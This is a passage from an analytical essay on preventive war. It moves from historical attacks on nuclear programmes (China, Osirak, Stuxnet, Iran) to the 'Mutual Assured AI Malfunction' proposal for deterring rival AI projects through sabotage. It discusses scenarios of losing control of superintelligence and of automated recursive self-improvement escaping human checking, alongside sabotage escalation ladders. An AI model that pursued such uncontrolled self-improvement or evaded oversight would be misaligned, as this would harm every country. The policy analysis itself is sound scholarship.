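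Fairly small changes to the numbers reverse the decision. If each side lost 0.2 a period from war, attacking would be worth 2.0 and waiting up to 2.5. If the first state had only a 60% chance of winning now, attacking would be worth 2.0 and waiting would still be worth 2.2. The example also assumes that a victory is permanent, but a country can rebuild a bombed reactor. If an attack held the rival back for only two periods, the state would get 0.6 in each of those periods and 0.4 in each of the other two. That adds up to 2.0, so the state would again do better to wait.

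A government that expects an attack can decide against a nuclear programme, whereas the rival in the example grows stronger whatever anybody does. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Monteiro summarises an article written with Alexandre Debs, which argues that preventive war over a new weapon requires some uncertainty about whether the rival is building it. If everyone could see perfectly what a state was building, the state would expect an attack and would not start, so there would be no war. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, published by Political Violence at Glance, gives the example of Iran, which has always called its nuclear programme peaceful, as it would whether or not this was true. An attacker in this position has to act on suspicion, and may be wrong about what the rival intends or where it is doing the work.

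### American plans against the Soviet Union and China

More Americans called for an attack on the Soviet Union after its first atomic test in August 1949. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, considered a surprise attack and advised against it. It estimated that atomic bombing alone would not make the Soviet Union surrender, and that Soviet armies could still overrun most of Europe and Asia. It also predicted that many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. That September the Air Force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if ordered to.

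China was a much weaker opponent, and President Kennedy came closer to acting against it. Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what Kennedy and his successor, Lyndon Johnson, considered. Kennedy feared that a nuclear China would threaten the American position throughout Asia. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the few Chinese facilities, then adding that maybe the Soviet Union could do it.

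The Joint Chiefs of Staff also thought Soviet cooperation was crucial. In April 1963 they sent the Pentagon a list of ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban, from propaganda and blockades to the use of a tactical nuclear weapon. They called open force unrealistic because China might break any promise it made under pressure, and they warned that China was likely to retaliate if the United States acted alone. They thought China might give way quickly if the Soviet Union cooperated.

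McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, over lunch in May. Dobrynin would not discuss it and complained instead about American plans to give West Germany a share in a NATO missile force. In July Kennedy told Averell Harriman, who was in Moscow to negotiate the test ban, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev denied that a nuclear China would threaten him and said the bomb would make China more restrained. It is hard to tell whether he believed this. The Soviet Union was quarrelling bitterly with China, but news that he had plotted with Washington against a fellow communist state would have badly damaged his standing with other communists.

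In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a raid by Taiwanese commandos if the United States would supply transport and technical assistance. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as Baotou, where the Americans believed China had a reactor, without being shot down. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba two years earlier. In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required a great many flights, which is probably why they also proposed looking into a nuclear attack on the same sites.

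Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, did the most to dampen interest in an attack. In October 1963 he argued that a few Chinese bombs would not alter the balance of power in Asia, since American forces could strike China and China could not strike back at the United States. In April 1964 he examined the ways of attacking. He found that destroying the targets completely from the air would take too many flights, and that a team of 100 Taiwanese saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not eliminate it. The Americans also might not know about every site. Even a successful attack would delay the programme by only four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground, and in the meantime China might attack Taiwan or American bases. By Powell's reasoning, all of this favours waiting, because the coming shift in power was small, the chance of success was modest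 and the effect would be temporary.

Johnson was right to worry about missing targets. American analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, which comes from reactors, and they mistook Baotou for the place that would make it. The bomb used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. Johnson described that plant as incomplete and perhaps impossible to complete, although it had already produced its first weapons-grade material in January 1964. Sabotaging Baotou would have left the source of the bomb's fuel untouched. The Americans also misjudged when China would be ready. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes an Air Force document warning of a possible test in late 1961. In August 1964 CIA analysts did not expect one before 1965.

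On 15 September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let China test a bomb than for the United States to attack China's nuclear programme alone and unprovoked. Johnson approved their advice the same day. They did not rule out an attack if war broke out for other reasons, or joint action with the Soviet Union. Ten days later Bundy again raised the idea of joint action with Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who took a Chinese bomb for granted and said it had no importance for either of their countries. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

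Burr and Richelson think the Soviet refusal effectively settled the matter, but President Johnson had ruled out acting alone before Dobrynin gave his answer. Johnson was also weeks away from an election, running as the peace candidate, and was anxious to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Kennedy's intentions are less clear. In 1988 Bundy dismissed the White House discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The bombing plan and the two approaches to Moscow show that the planning was serious, but not what Kennedy would have done if Khrushchev had said yes.

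Kennedy had feared that a nuclear-armed China would turn on its neighbours. Instead, in August 1969, during fighting on the Soviet–Chinese border, the Soviet Union threatened to attack China's nuclear sites. President Nixon learned that Soviet leaders were far more worried about the Chinese bomb than he was. By then China could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union did not attack.

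### Osirak

In 1977 Israel proposed joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear programme to Iran, which was not interested. According to *Israel's Attack on Osiraq*, Israel also tried to slow the programme through diplomatic pressure. Its main worry was Osirak, a research reactor that France was supplying to Iraq. Iran changed its mind after Iraq invaded it in September 1980, and within days its jets bombed the site, but did little damage. On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the unfinished reactor, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to FlaglerLive. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust.

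Many politicians came to see the raid as a model. Bill Clinton later called it "a really good thing" that had kept Saddam from getting nuclear weapons. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, doubts that it delayed an Iraqi bomb at all, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. Arms Control Wonk (2005) followed up Reiter's sources and agreed. In memoirs and interviews, Iraqi nuclear scientists all denied that Osirak was part of a secret weapons programme and said that Saddam's secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb began within days of the raid.

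RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak* (2012) quotes Reiter's figures, which show Iraq's nuclear programme growing from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraqi scientists may have had reasons to play down their pre-1981 work, but a 1981 analysis by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) supports their account of the reactor. It found that Iraq could have got only small amounts of bomb material from Osirak and that inspectors would have noticed.

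*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) draws on new Iraqi sources and reaches a more mixed verdict. The raid set off a secret weapons programme but forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical route. The programme was very inefficient, yet ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief adds that Iraq wanted Osirak for know-how it would need if it later acquired a reactor better suited to making plutonium. Israel may therefore have been right to fear where the programme was heading. Saddam might have begun a secret programme at some point without the raid, though the timing makes it likely that the raid set this one off.

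The Gulf War of 1991 finally stopped Iraq's nuclear programme, but that war followed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and had nothing to do with Osirak. Even then, American bombers missed some of the nuclear sites, in part because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, it might have built a bomb, and people might now blame the 1981 raid for it.

Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. A country with a single research site may decide that rebuilding costs too much. A country that is already learning to make its own bomb material might either give up or rebuild. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild quickly, and an attack gives its leaders a new reason to want a deterrent. She offers this only as a plausible hypothesis, and it would be difficult to test because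 there have been so few attacks.

### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

Iran had reached the last of these stages by about 2010. It was enriching uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that separate out the kind of uranium a bomb needs. It had also spread its nuclear work across many sites, and Fuhrmann lists six facilities that an attacker would probably have had to destroy.

The first serious attack was Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has admitted it. The worm took over the equipment that controlled the centrifuges at Natanz and changed their speed until they broke, while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges and continued enriching.

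In Powell's terms, Stuxnet did little to stop the coming shift in power, but it did the attackers so little harm that even a short delay made it worthwhile. They did not have to send aircraft over Iran, and Iranian engineers could at first blame the broken machines on bad parts or their own mistakes. Iran did not go to war when it learned of the sabotage. Later proposals to deter a rival's AI project by threatening to sabotage it rely partly on attacks of this kind.

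Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders on 13 June 2025. On 22 June the United States hit the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow and a complex at Isfahan. Fordow lies deep inside a mountain, and only the United States had bombs that were likely to reach it. Both attackers had less to fear from retaliation than in earlier years, because in 2024 Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and crippled Hezbollah, the Lebanese militia whose rockets Iran had counted on to deter an attack. Iran fired hundreds of missiles at Israel and a small number at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire took hold on 24 June.

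Israel attacked first, and the United States, its much stronger ally, joined nine days later, when Israeli aircraft already controlled much of the sky. Israel's attack made it less risky for the United States to follow. The approaches to Moscow in 1963 and 1964 could not reduce the risk of joining in this way, because no country had yet attacked.

The bombing badly damaged the enrichment plants, but it was unclear what had happened to the uranium that Iran had already enriched to 60%, a short step from weapons grade. The IAEA put this stock at about 440 kilograms before the attack, but could not check it in the months afterwards because Iran kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in a 2011 brief that an attack could speed up Iran's development of a bomb, because Iran could already make the material for one and its leaders did not seem to have agreed to build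 it.

Chellaney (2025) made a similar prediction in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, an opinion column from the first week of the war, and added that Israel could have been more patient because it had strong conventional forces and undeclared nuclear weapons. Eighteen months is too short to judge the prediction, because Iraq's secret programme was almost ten years old before a war exposed it.

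### Why most governments held back

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it, and tested statistically what made this more likely. They found that it was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict, if the target had a highly autocratic government, or if the states' foreign policy interests differed sharply. For example, Israel attacked Iraq, which had fought against it in two wars, but did not attack Algeria, an unfriendly country that may also have wanted a bomb. Fox and colleagues reran the analysis in 2020 with the original data and code and got the same estimate for violent conflict. This confirms the calculation, but it does not show that the result would hold with different cases or methods.

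In the 2009 version of the paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps also disputed the common view that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deters attackers. They found that states will accept severe consequences if they think a rival's bomb would be dangerous enough. This seems to contradict the American documents on China, in which both fears appear often, perhaps partly because the data include plans that governments dropped as well as raids they carried out. Kennedy's government planned an attack because it felt threatened, but Johnson's declined to carry one out because of what might follow. Such data can show which programmes governments plan to attack, but they are less useful for explaining why a government abandons its plan.

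Governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear programme often looked for someone else to join the attack or carry it out for them. These examples come from Fuhrmann's survey and the documents on China.

| Target | State that wanted an attack | Whom it approached or hoped to involve | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Soviet Union, which refused | No attack |
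| South Africa, 1970s | Soviet Union | United States, which refused | No attack |
| Iraq, 1977–81 | Israel | Iran, which refused in 1977 | Iran did minor damage in 1980; Israel destroyed the reactor in 1981 |
| Israel, after 1981 | Libya | Iraq and the Soviet Union, which showed little interest | No attack |
| Pakistan, 1980s | India | Israel, for a joint operation | India called it off |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | United States, which refused | Israel attacked alone |

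A volunteer's dilemma, in which each party hopes that another will do the job, better describes the side that was asking for help than the states that refused. The United States wanted the Chinese programme stopped, but not enough to do it alone. The states that refused may not have been hoping that someone else would act. Khrushchev said that he saw no great danger in a Chinese bomb, and if he meant it, he had no interest in stopping the programme.

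Israel was the only one of these states that attacked on its own after a refusal. In 1981 and 2007 it faced a single critical site, which made success likely, and an enemy it had fought before, which made the threat seem great. In 1964 the United States faced several sites, some of which it had misidentified, and it already had the nuclear forces to deter China. Powell describes a second route to war that fits this difference. A state may attack if it expects that deterring a rival year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat once. Deterring China added little to what the United States was already spending. Israel is small and within easy reach of its enemies, and its leaders doubted they could rely on deterrence at all.

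Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, but India called it off at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation, and an attack could well have started a war. In 1994 the United States was prepared to risk war over North Korea's nuclear programme, according to its defence secretary, William Perry, but it accepted a diplomatic bargain instead, which held for some years.

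Fear of condemnation also kept the United States from bombing a reactor that Syria was building with North Korean help. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb it in 2007. Bush later wrote that the US Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a sovereign country without warning would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor itself that September, and few foreign leaders condemned the attack.

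## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction: deterrence by threat of sabotage

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for dominance through AI. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put it forward in 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, in a paper called *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under MAIM, states would make it known in advance that they were ready to attack, whereas governments that considered attacking nuclear programmes usually kept their plans secret. The hope is that rivals would hold back, so nobody would have to carry out the threat.

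### The proposal

The argument begins with two dangers to a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. A rival that kept control of the system could invent new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even neutralise other countries' nuclear forces. If the rival lost control, the system would endanger every country. A promise to use superintelligence peacefully would offer little reassurance, because nobody could enforce it and it would not prevent an accident. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the paper against its critics and adds that even the rival's allies would have reason to fear a loss of control.

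Both dangers are greatest during what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Each generation of systems would design the next, so a country only a few months ahead might turn its lead into an overwhelming one. People would also have little chance to check what the systems were building. A recursion is therefore the main activity that Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to deter.

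They arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. A state would first spy on a suspicious project to learn how far it had got. It could then secretly disrupt the project, openly hack its computers, and eventually destroy data centres by force. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay by David Abecassis, also includes wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI at the top of the ladder. Escalating gradually gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

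Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang predict that powerful states will threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, whether or not anyone advises it, because the stakes are so high and large data centres are vulnerable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also treats mutual sabotage threats as a possible default. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also recommend making these threats more orderly. Governments would discuss which projects they could not tolerate, make the escalation ladder clear to each other, accept some form of inspection, and refrain from protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them.

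Wildeford and Delaney objected in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the paper blurred its prediction with its recommendation. A person could expect sabotage and still think it foolish for a country to leave its data centres exposed. Delaney later separated the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* and described what a government that wanted this kind of deterrence might do. It could build data centres far from other important sites, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. It could also forgo the strongest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

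MAIM is stable only if states tolerate a kind of exposure that few governments would easily accept. In Coe and Vaynman's model, this kind of exposure leads states to turn inspectors away. A government might tolerate it if it trusted rivals to attack only a dangerous AI project. But AI infrastructure is closely tied to the rest of a country's economy and armed forces, and Delaney warns that the victim may take an attack on it for something larger than the attacker intended.

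### From retaliation to prevention

Nuclear deterrence depends on the threat of retaliation. Each side keeps enough weapons in submarines, silos and mobile launchers that some would survive a surprise attack and could devastate the attacker in return. Both sides therefore know that they cannot gain by launching first. Under this condition, called Mutual Assured Destruction, each side can keep its arsenal and faces retaliation only if it uses it. Governments can also wait for clear evidence of an attack before responding, because some of their weapons would survive.

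A state that relied on MAIM could not wait in this way. It would have to act before its rival had superintelligence, because afterwards it might be unable to. To do that, it would need to detect the project early, judge that the project had crossed a line both sides understand, and have a working means of sabotage.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a response | A nuclear attack | A project that might lead to dominance through AI |
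| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the rival has the capability |
| How a state detects the trigger | Warning systems that track missiles | Spying, and perhaps inspection |
| What the response does | Devastates the attacker's country | Delays or ends the project |
| What keeps the arrangement stable | Weapons that can survive a first strike | AI projects that rivals can still damage |

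The last row contains the largest difference. In the nuclear case, each side feels safer because its most important weapons are hard to destroy, whereas MAIM requires each side's most important AI projects to remain easy to damage. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that this inverts the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to strike first successfully.

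Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work. An attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, the means of retaliation survive, retaliation almost certainly succeeds, the weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides understand all of this. They conclude that MAIM clearly lacks four of these features and may lack the other three.

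Hendrycks and Khoja reply that some of the seven are irrelevant. MAIM does not involve retaliation, so a state can sabotage a project without forces that can survive a first strike. The victim also does not need to know who was responsible, because a government that expects somebody to wreck its project already has a reason not to start. Both answers are good, but they also mean that the long nuclear peace is no evidence that MAIM would work, since MAIM operates so differently from nuclear deterrence.

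Hendrycks and Khoja prefer to compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That comparison is closer but not very encouraging. Iran knew for years that it might be attacked, but it kept enriching uranium both before and after Stuxnet. It also had no nuclear weapons to threaten its attackers with, whereas the United States and China both have them.

### Seeing the danger in time

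A state cannot sabotage a project it has not noticed. Wildeford and Delaney point out that developers might hide their data centres or spread the work over many sites, and that a foreign government may find it hard to judge even a project carried out in the open. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes this its main objection to MAIM. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI cannot be counted the way planes and missiles can.

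Even without secrecy, rivals could find it hard to judge what a model will be able to do. According to MIRI, AI companies have not been able to predict how good their own next model will be at a particular task, such as finding flaws in software. A model can also improve a good deal after its main training, as engineers refine it and give it tools, so an accurate report that a spy obtained in March might be out of date by June.

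Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little justification to watch rival AI projects, that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax, and that inspections could later supplement spying. MIRI objects that the last step is circular. The original paper argues that the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to admit inspectors, but a state can't make that threat convincingly unless it can tell when to carry it out, which may require inspectors. Good spying could solve this problem while companies remain easy to penetrate, but companies have strong reasons to improve their security, if only to protect their models from theft.

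Even a state that noticed a recursion might have too little time to stop it. Suppose spies needed two months to detect the recursion and leaders needed another two to agree on a response. If the recursion took six months to produce superintelligence, sabotage would have two months to take effect. If it took three months, superintelligence would arrive before the leaders had decided. MIRI thinks it plausible that a recursion would be too fast to catch. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time at months to years, which would leave rivals plenty of time.

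A very slow recursion would also be a problem for MAIM. Delaney observes that if progress is slow, the leading country may never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone, so its rivals have no need to attack. The threat therefore matters most if the process takes between months and years. Mazarr expects slower and more uneven progress, with superintelligence emerging in many small steps and reaching some fields long before others. On that view, no single advance would give a country absolute dominance, and a war to prevent one would be fought over a danger that did not exist. The available evidence is not enough to determine how fast a recursion would be, and a government would have to choose its policy without knowing.

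The remaining difficulty in this group is deciding where to set the red line, the point at which a state would respond. Wildeford and Delaney worry about "salami slicing", in which a country moves towards superintelligence in steps so small that none of them seems worth a war. MIRI notes that AI already speeds up the work of AI researchers and that the speed-up will grow smoothly, so there may be no clear point at which human research gives way to recursive self-improvement.

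Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a huge fleet of AI systems designing its own successors without human help would clearly cross the line. They also argue that deterrence can work without exact lines. American generals have indicated that the United States might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. They have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney adds that NATO countries have no precise rule for when they would shoot down a Russian aircraft, but the possibility still makes Russia more careful.

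These examples show that a vague threshold can deter. But a power cut across several states or a foreign jet in NATO airspace is hard to overlook, while an automated laboratory may look from outside much like a busy ordinary one. Deterrence can work with a vague red line if rivals can see each other's work, or with poor visibility if the red line is as obvious as a missile launch. MAIM in its original form would have both problems, so the objection still stands.

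Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that early, limited attacks could warn a rival that it had gone too far. This is hard to reconcile with their point that the victim need not know who sabotaged it. A government that mistakes sabotage for a fault, as Iran at first did with Stuxnet, will not realize it has been warned.

MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Outsiders can observe these more easily, and a state would have years to respond. MIRI admits that this would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. Governments would also have to threaten force over chip factories and data centres that were not yet dangerous, which would be harder to justify than attacking a runaway recursion.

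### How much sabotage could achieve

Deterrence can work by denial, which convinces a rival that its project will fail, or by punishment, which threatens to harm the rival even if the project succeeds. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder rely on denial. MIRI doubts that sabotage could do much to stop a project. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved copy if something goes wrong. An attack on the hardware would have to reach different kinds of machines, run by different organisations, before anyone stopped it. Even the Stuxnet cyberattack broke only a small share of Iran's centrifuges.

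Abecassis also took part in tabletop exercises, in which people play governments in an imagined crisis. The American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides, but did not stop AI development in any of the games Abecassis saw, even when they included physical strikes. The sample is small, as noted in the essay, and the results depend partly on what the designers and players believe about sabotage.

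Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about what attackers could do. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Protecting the data centres and supply chains would take time and money that a developer would rather spend on research. Their argument about chips is probably the strongest, because saved copies of a model are of little use without machines to run them. But a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and a state that interrupted the supply would harm many countries besides its target.

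Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, criticised the proposal soon after it appeared, in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They saw no way for either the United States or China to hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that the threat of sabotage might not deter anyone even if the sabotage itself would work, because a state that gives up its project under threat loses much the same thing as one that continues and has its project destroyed.

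A hypothetical example illustrates the second point. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 1,000 units to a government and finishing the project would cost 50. If rivals had a 90% chance of stopping the project, the government would still expect to gain 50 by trying (10% of 1,000, minus 50). Sabotage would deter it only if the chance of stopping the project were above 95%. If failure also brought a punishment worth 200, such as attacks on other targets, a chance of about 79% would be enough. A cautious government might give up sooner, as MIRI notes, because leaders often dislike gambling with large investments even when the odds favour it. The risk of losing control would also make superintelligence less attractive.

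Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. Attacks and the effort of guarding against them would slow the rival. States could reserve their most serious threats for the riskiest methods, especially a recursion, to push the rival towards safer ones. If the rival hardened its project and refused all talks, its intentions would be clear and other states could justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable case for sabotage as a way to gain time, but in making it they concede much of the RAND objection, because the stronger measures would be punishment, which MIRI considers more dangerous and more likely to escalate.

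*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and secret sabotage, states could only threaten to use missiles, and calls this "a dangerously unstable situation".

### A prize that rewards haste

If superintelligence gives its first owner control over everyone else, a state threatened with sabotage can escape the threat by reaching superintelligence before anyone attacks. Mazarr and his colleagues thought this a serious weakness in this kind of deterrence. The threat might therefore lead a government to hide its project or cut short its safety tests.

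Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, uses a formal model to show why fear of disaster may not slow such a race. Two sides are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. In the simplest version, the first side to deploy it bears a cost *I*. With probability *π*, the system works safely and that side takes the whole prize *V*. Otherwise, both sides suffer a loss *D*. The first side's expected payoff is therefore *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other side's is −(1 − *π*)*D*.

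Suppose that the prize is worth 50, deployment costs 10, the chance of safety is 80% and each side would lose 500 in a disaster. Going first is worth 40 − 100 − 10 = −70, and coming second is worth −100, so going first is better by 30. If each side would lose 1,000 instead, the figures become −170 and −200, but the difference is still 30. The expected loss from a disaster cancels out because it is the same whether a side goes first or second.

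With the original numbers, each side prefers to deploy first if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but deployment has a net benefit only above 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". A larger disaster widens it by raising only the upper limit, which is 262.5 in the second example.

A government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's has a further reason to hurry. If it thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and the rival's only 70%, coming second is worth −150, and the advantage of going first rises from 30 to 80. In this version, the incentive to race grows with the size of the possible disaster.

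The result depends heavily on the assumption that one side will deploy if the other does not. If both waited, both would get 0, which is better than −70. Tan contrasts the model with an earlier one, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose whether to race before the race has begun. In that model, restraint can be stable if the danger is larger than the advantage of going first, much as in a stag hunt. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that shared risks could create conditions for cooperation. Tan's model better describes two governments that no longer trust each other to hold back.

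Tan proposes a penalty that falls only on whoever deploys first, because the disaster falls on both sides alike and so deters neither. Regulators would require a large deposit, which a developer would lose by deploying a system without an independent safety certificate. In the first example, an expected penalty of more than 30 would make waiting the better choice. No regulator has authority over both the United States and China, but MAIM's threat of sabotage could serve as a similar penalty, since the damage would fall mainly on the side that raced.

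The sabotage would have this effect only if it came before deployment. A government that thought it could deploy before being sabotaged would expect no penalty and would have a strong reason to go faster. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most such objections are about the race to superintelligence, which would be dangerous with or without their proposal. They are right that states would be tempted to attack even without MAIM. But an explicit threat gives the leading country a deadline it might not otherwise have had, so the objection that MAIM encourages haste still applies.

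### Would a government carry out the threat?

Delaney divides this question into three, taking the United States as the leader and China as the potential attacker. China would first have to expect that an American superintelligence would leave it almost powerless, which Delaney thinks is 70% likely. If China did expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it would carry out attacks severe enough to delay American AI development by at least six months. If it attacked, Delaney gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that MAIM would work as its proponents predict.

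The same estimates imply about a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China would attack and the United States would not back down. The result might be a major war, or a race that continued in underground data centres. These numbers are one researcher's judgement. Delaney points out that they depend on each other, because China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce American retaliation.

The first question depends partly on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. James Fearon is sceptical that it could, in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). In Rendall and colleagues' summary, he argues that a country could protect its nuclear arsenal with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. A country confident of this could let a rival finish its project and still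 deter an attack, much as the United States accepted a Chinese bomb in 1964. Rendall and colleagues report that others fear advanced AI might find hidden submarines or build an impenetrable missile defence.

An attacker would have to consider the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer to risk American dominance than to risk nuclear war. The United States could also use deterrence to defeat MAIM by promising massive retaliation for any attack on its AI projects.

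Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine that the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looked harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see evidence of it. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's leading systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves. A crisis over Taiwan could make an attack even more likely. Delaney observes that strikes on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting.

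Hendrycks and Khoja expect that as the danger becomes clearer, governments will eventually see a unilateral attempt to build superintelligence as an act of aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. Mutual Assured Destruction would also have sounded absurd in 1930. This change may happen, but several governments would have to adopt this view before the first dangerous project was finished.

The threat probably becomes less credible higher up the escalation ladder. States already spy on and hack each other, so a threat to secretly disrupt a rival's project is easy to believe, but such attacks would mostly cause delay. Only open strikes on another nuclear power's territory might end a project, and threats of those are the hardest to believe.

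The country in second place may not be the first to strike. China can hope to catch up with the United States or steal its models. Russia has much less chance of competing, and Delaney thinks it may have more reason to attack, as do Hendrycks and Khoja. If China and Russia both wanted to stop an American project, they would be in something like a volunteer's dilemma, since either could act for both but only the one that acted would face retaliation. Each would have good reason to wait for the other if the attack were a missile strike. Secret sabotage reduces this problem, because an attacker that expects to remain unidentified loses little by going first.

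### Exposed or protected

In 2026, Mazarr found that neither the United States nor China seemed to be thinking in terms of MAIM yet. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay there. Most reports on Chinese official thinking suggested that experts there saw the competition as gradual, believed that using AI mattered as much as having the best model, and did not expect a moment of profound strategic defeat. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues similarly wrote that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But they quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which is closer to the attitude that MAIM's proponents expect to cause trouble.

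Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, reverses much of the proposal. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would watch the other closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and make its own AI infrastructure harder to damage by hiding and dispersing it and adding spare capacity. An attacker could then expect to achieve little, and a state that survived an attack could retaliate, as with nuclear weapons.

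Other American proposals from 2026 also favour protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to prepare defences against whatever weapons a rival's AI might produce. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race turns out, without trying to win or slow it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, looks for ways to deter attacks on American AI companies. It warns that publicly naming these companies as strategic assets could backfire by drawing attention to their value and vulnerability.

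Promises not to attack face the usual commitment problem, because a government might break its promise if it learned that its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage. Mazarr accepts that such promises would be weak while the two countries trust each other so little, but sees them as a base for further measures. Hendrycks and Khoja think heavily protected projects would cause panic, because neither side could see what the other was building or stop it. If superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects, a protected project poses little threat and protection makes an attack pointless. If it arrives suddenly, protection could convince a frightened rival that it must attack before the defences are finished.

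## OpenAI's shutdown of its own model after the Hugging Face incident

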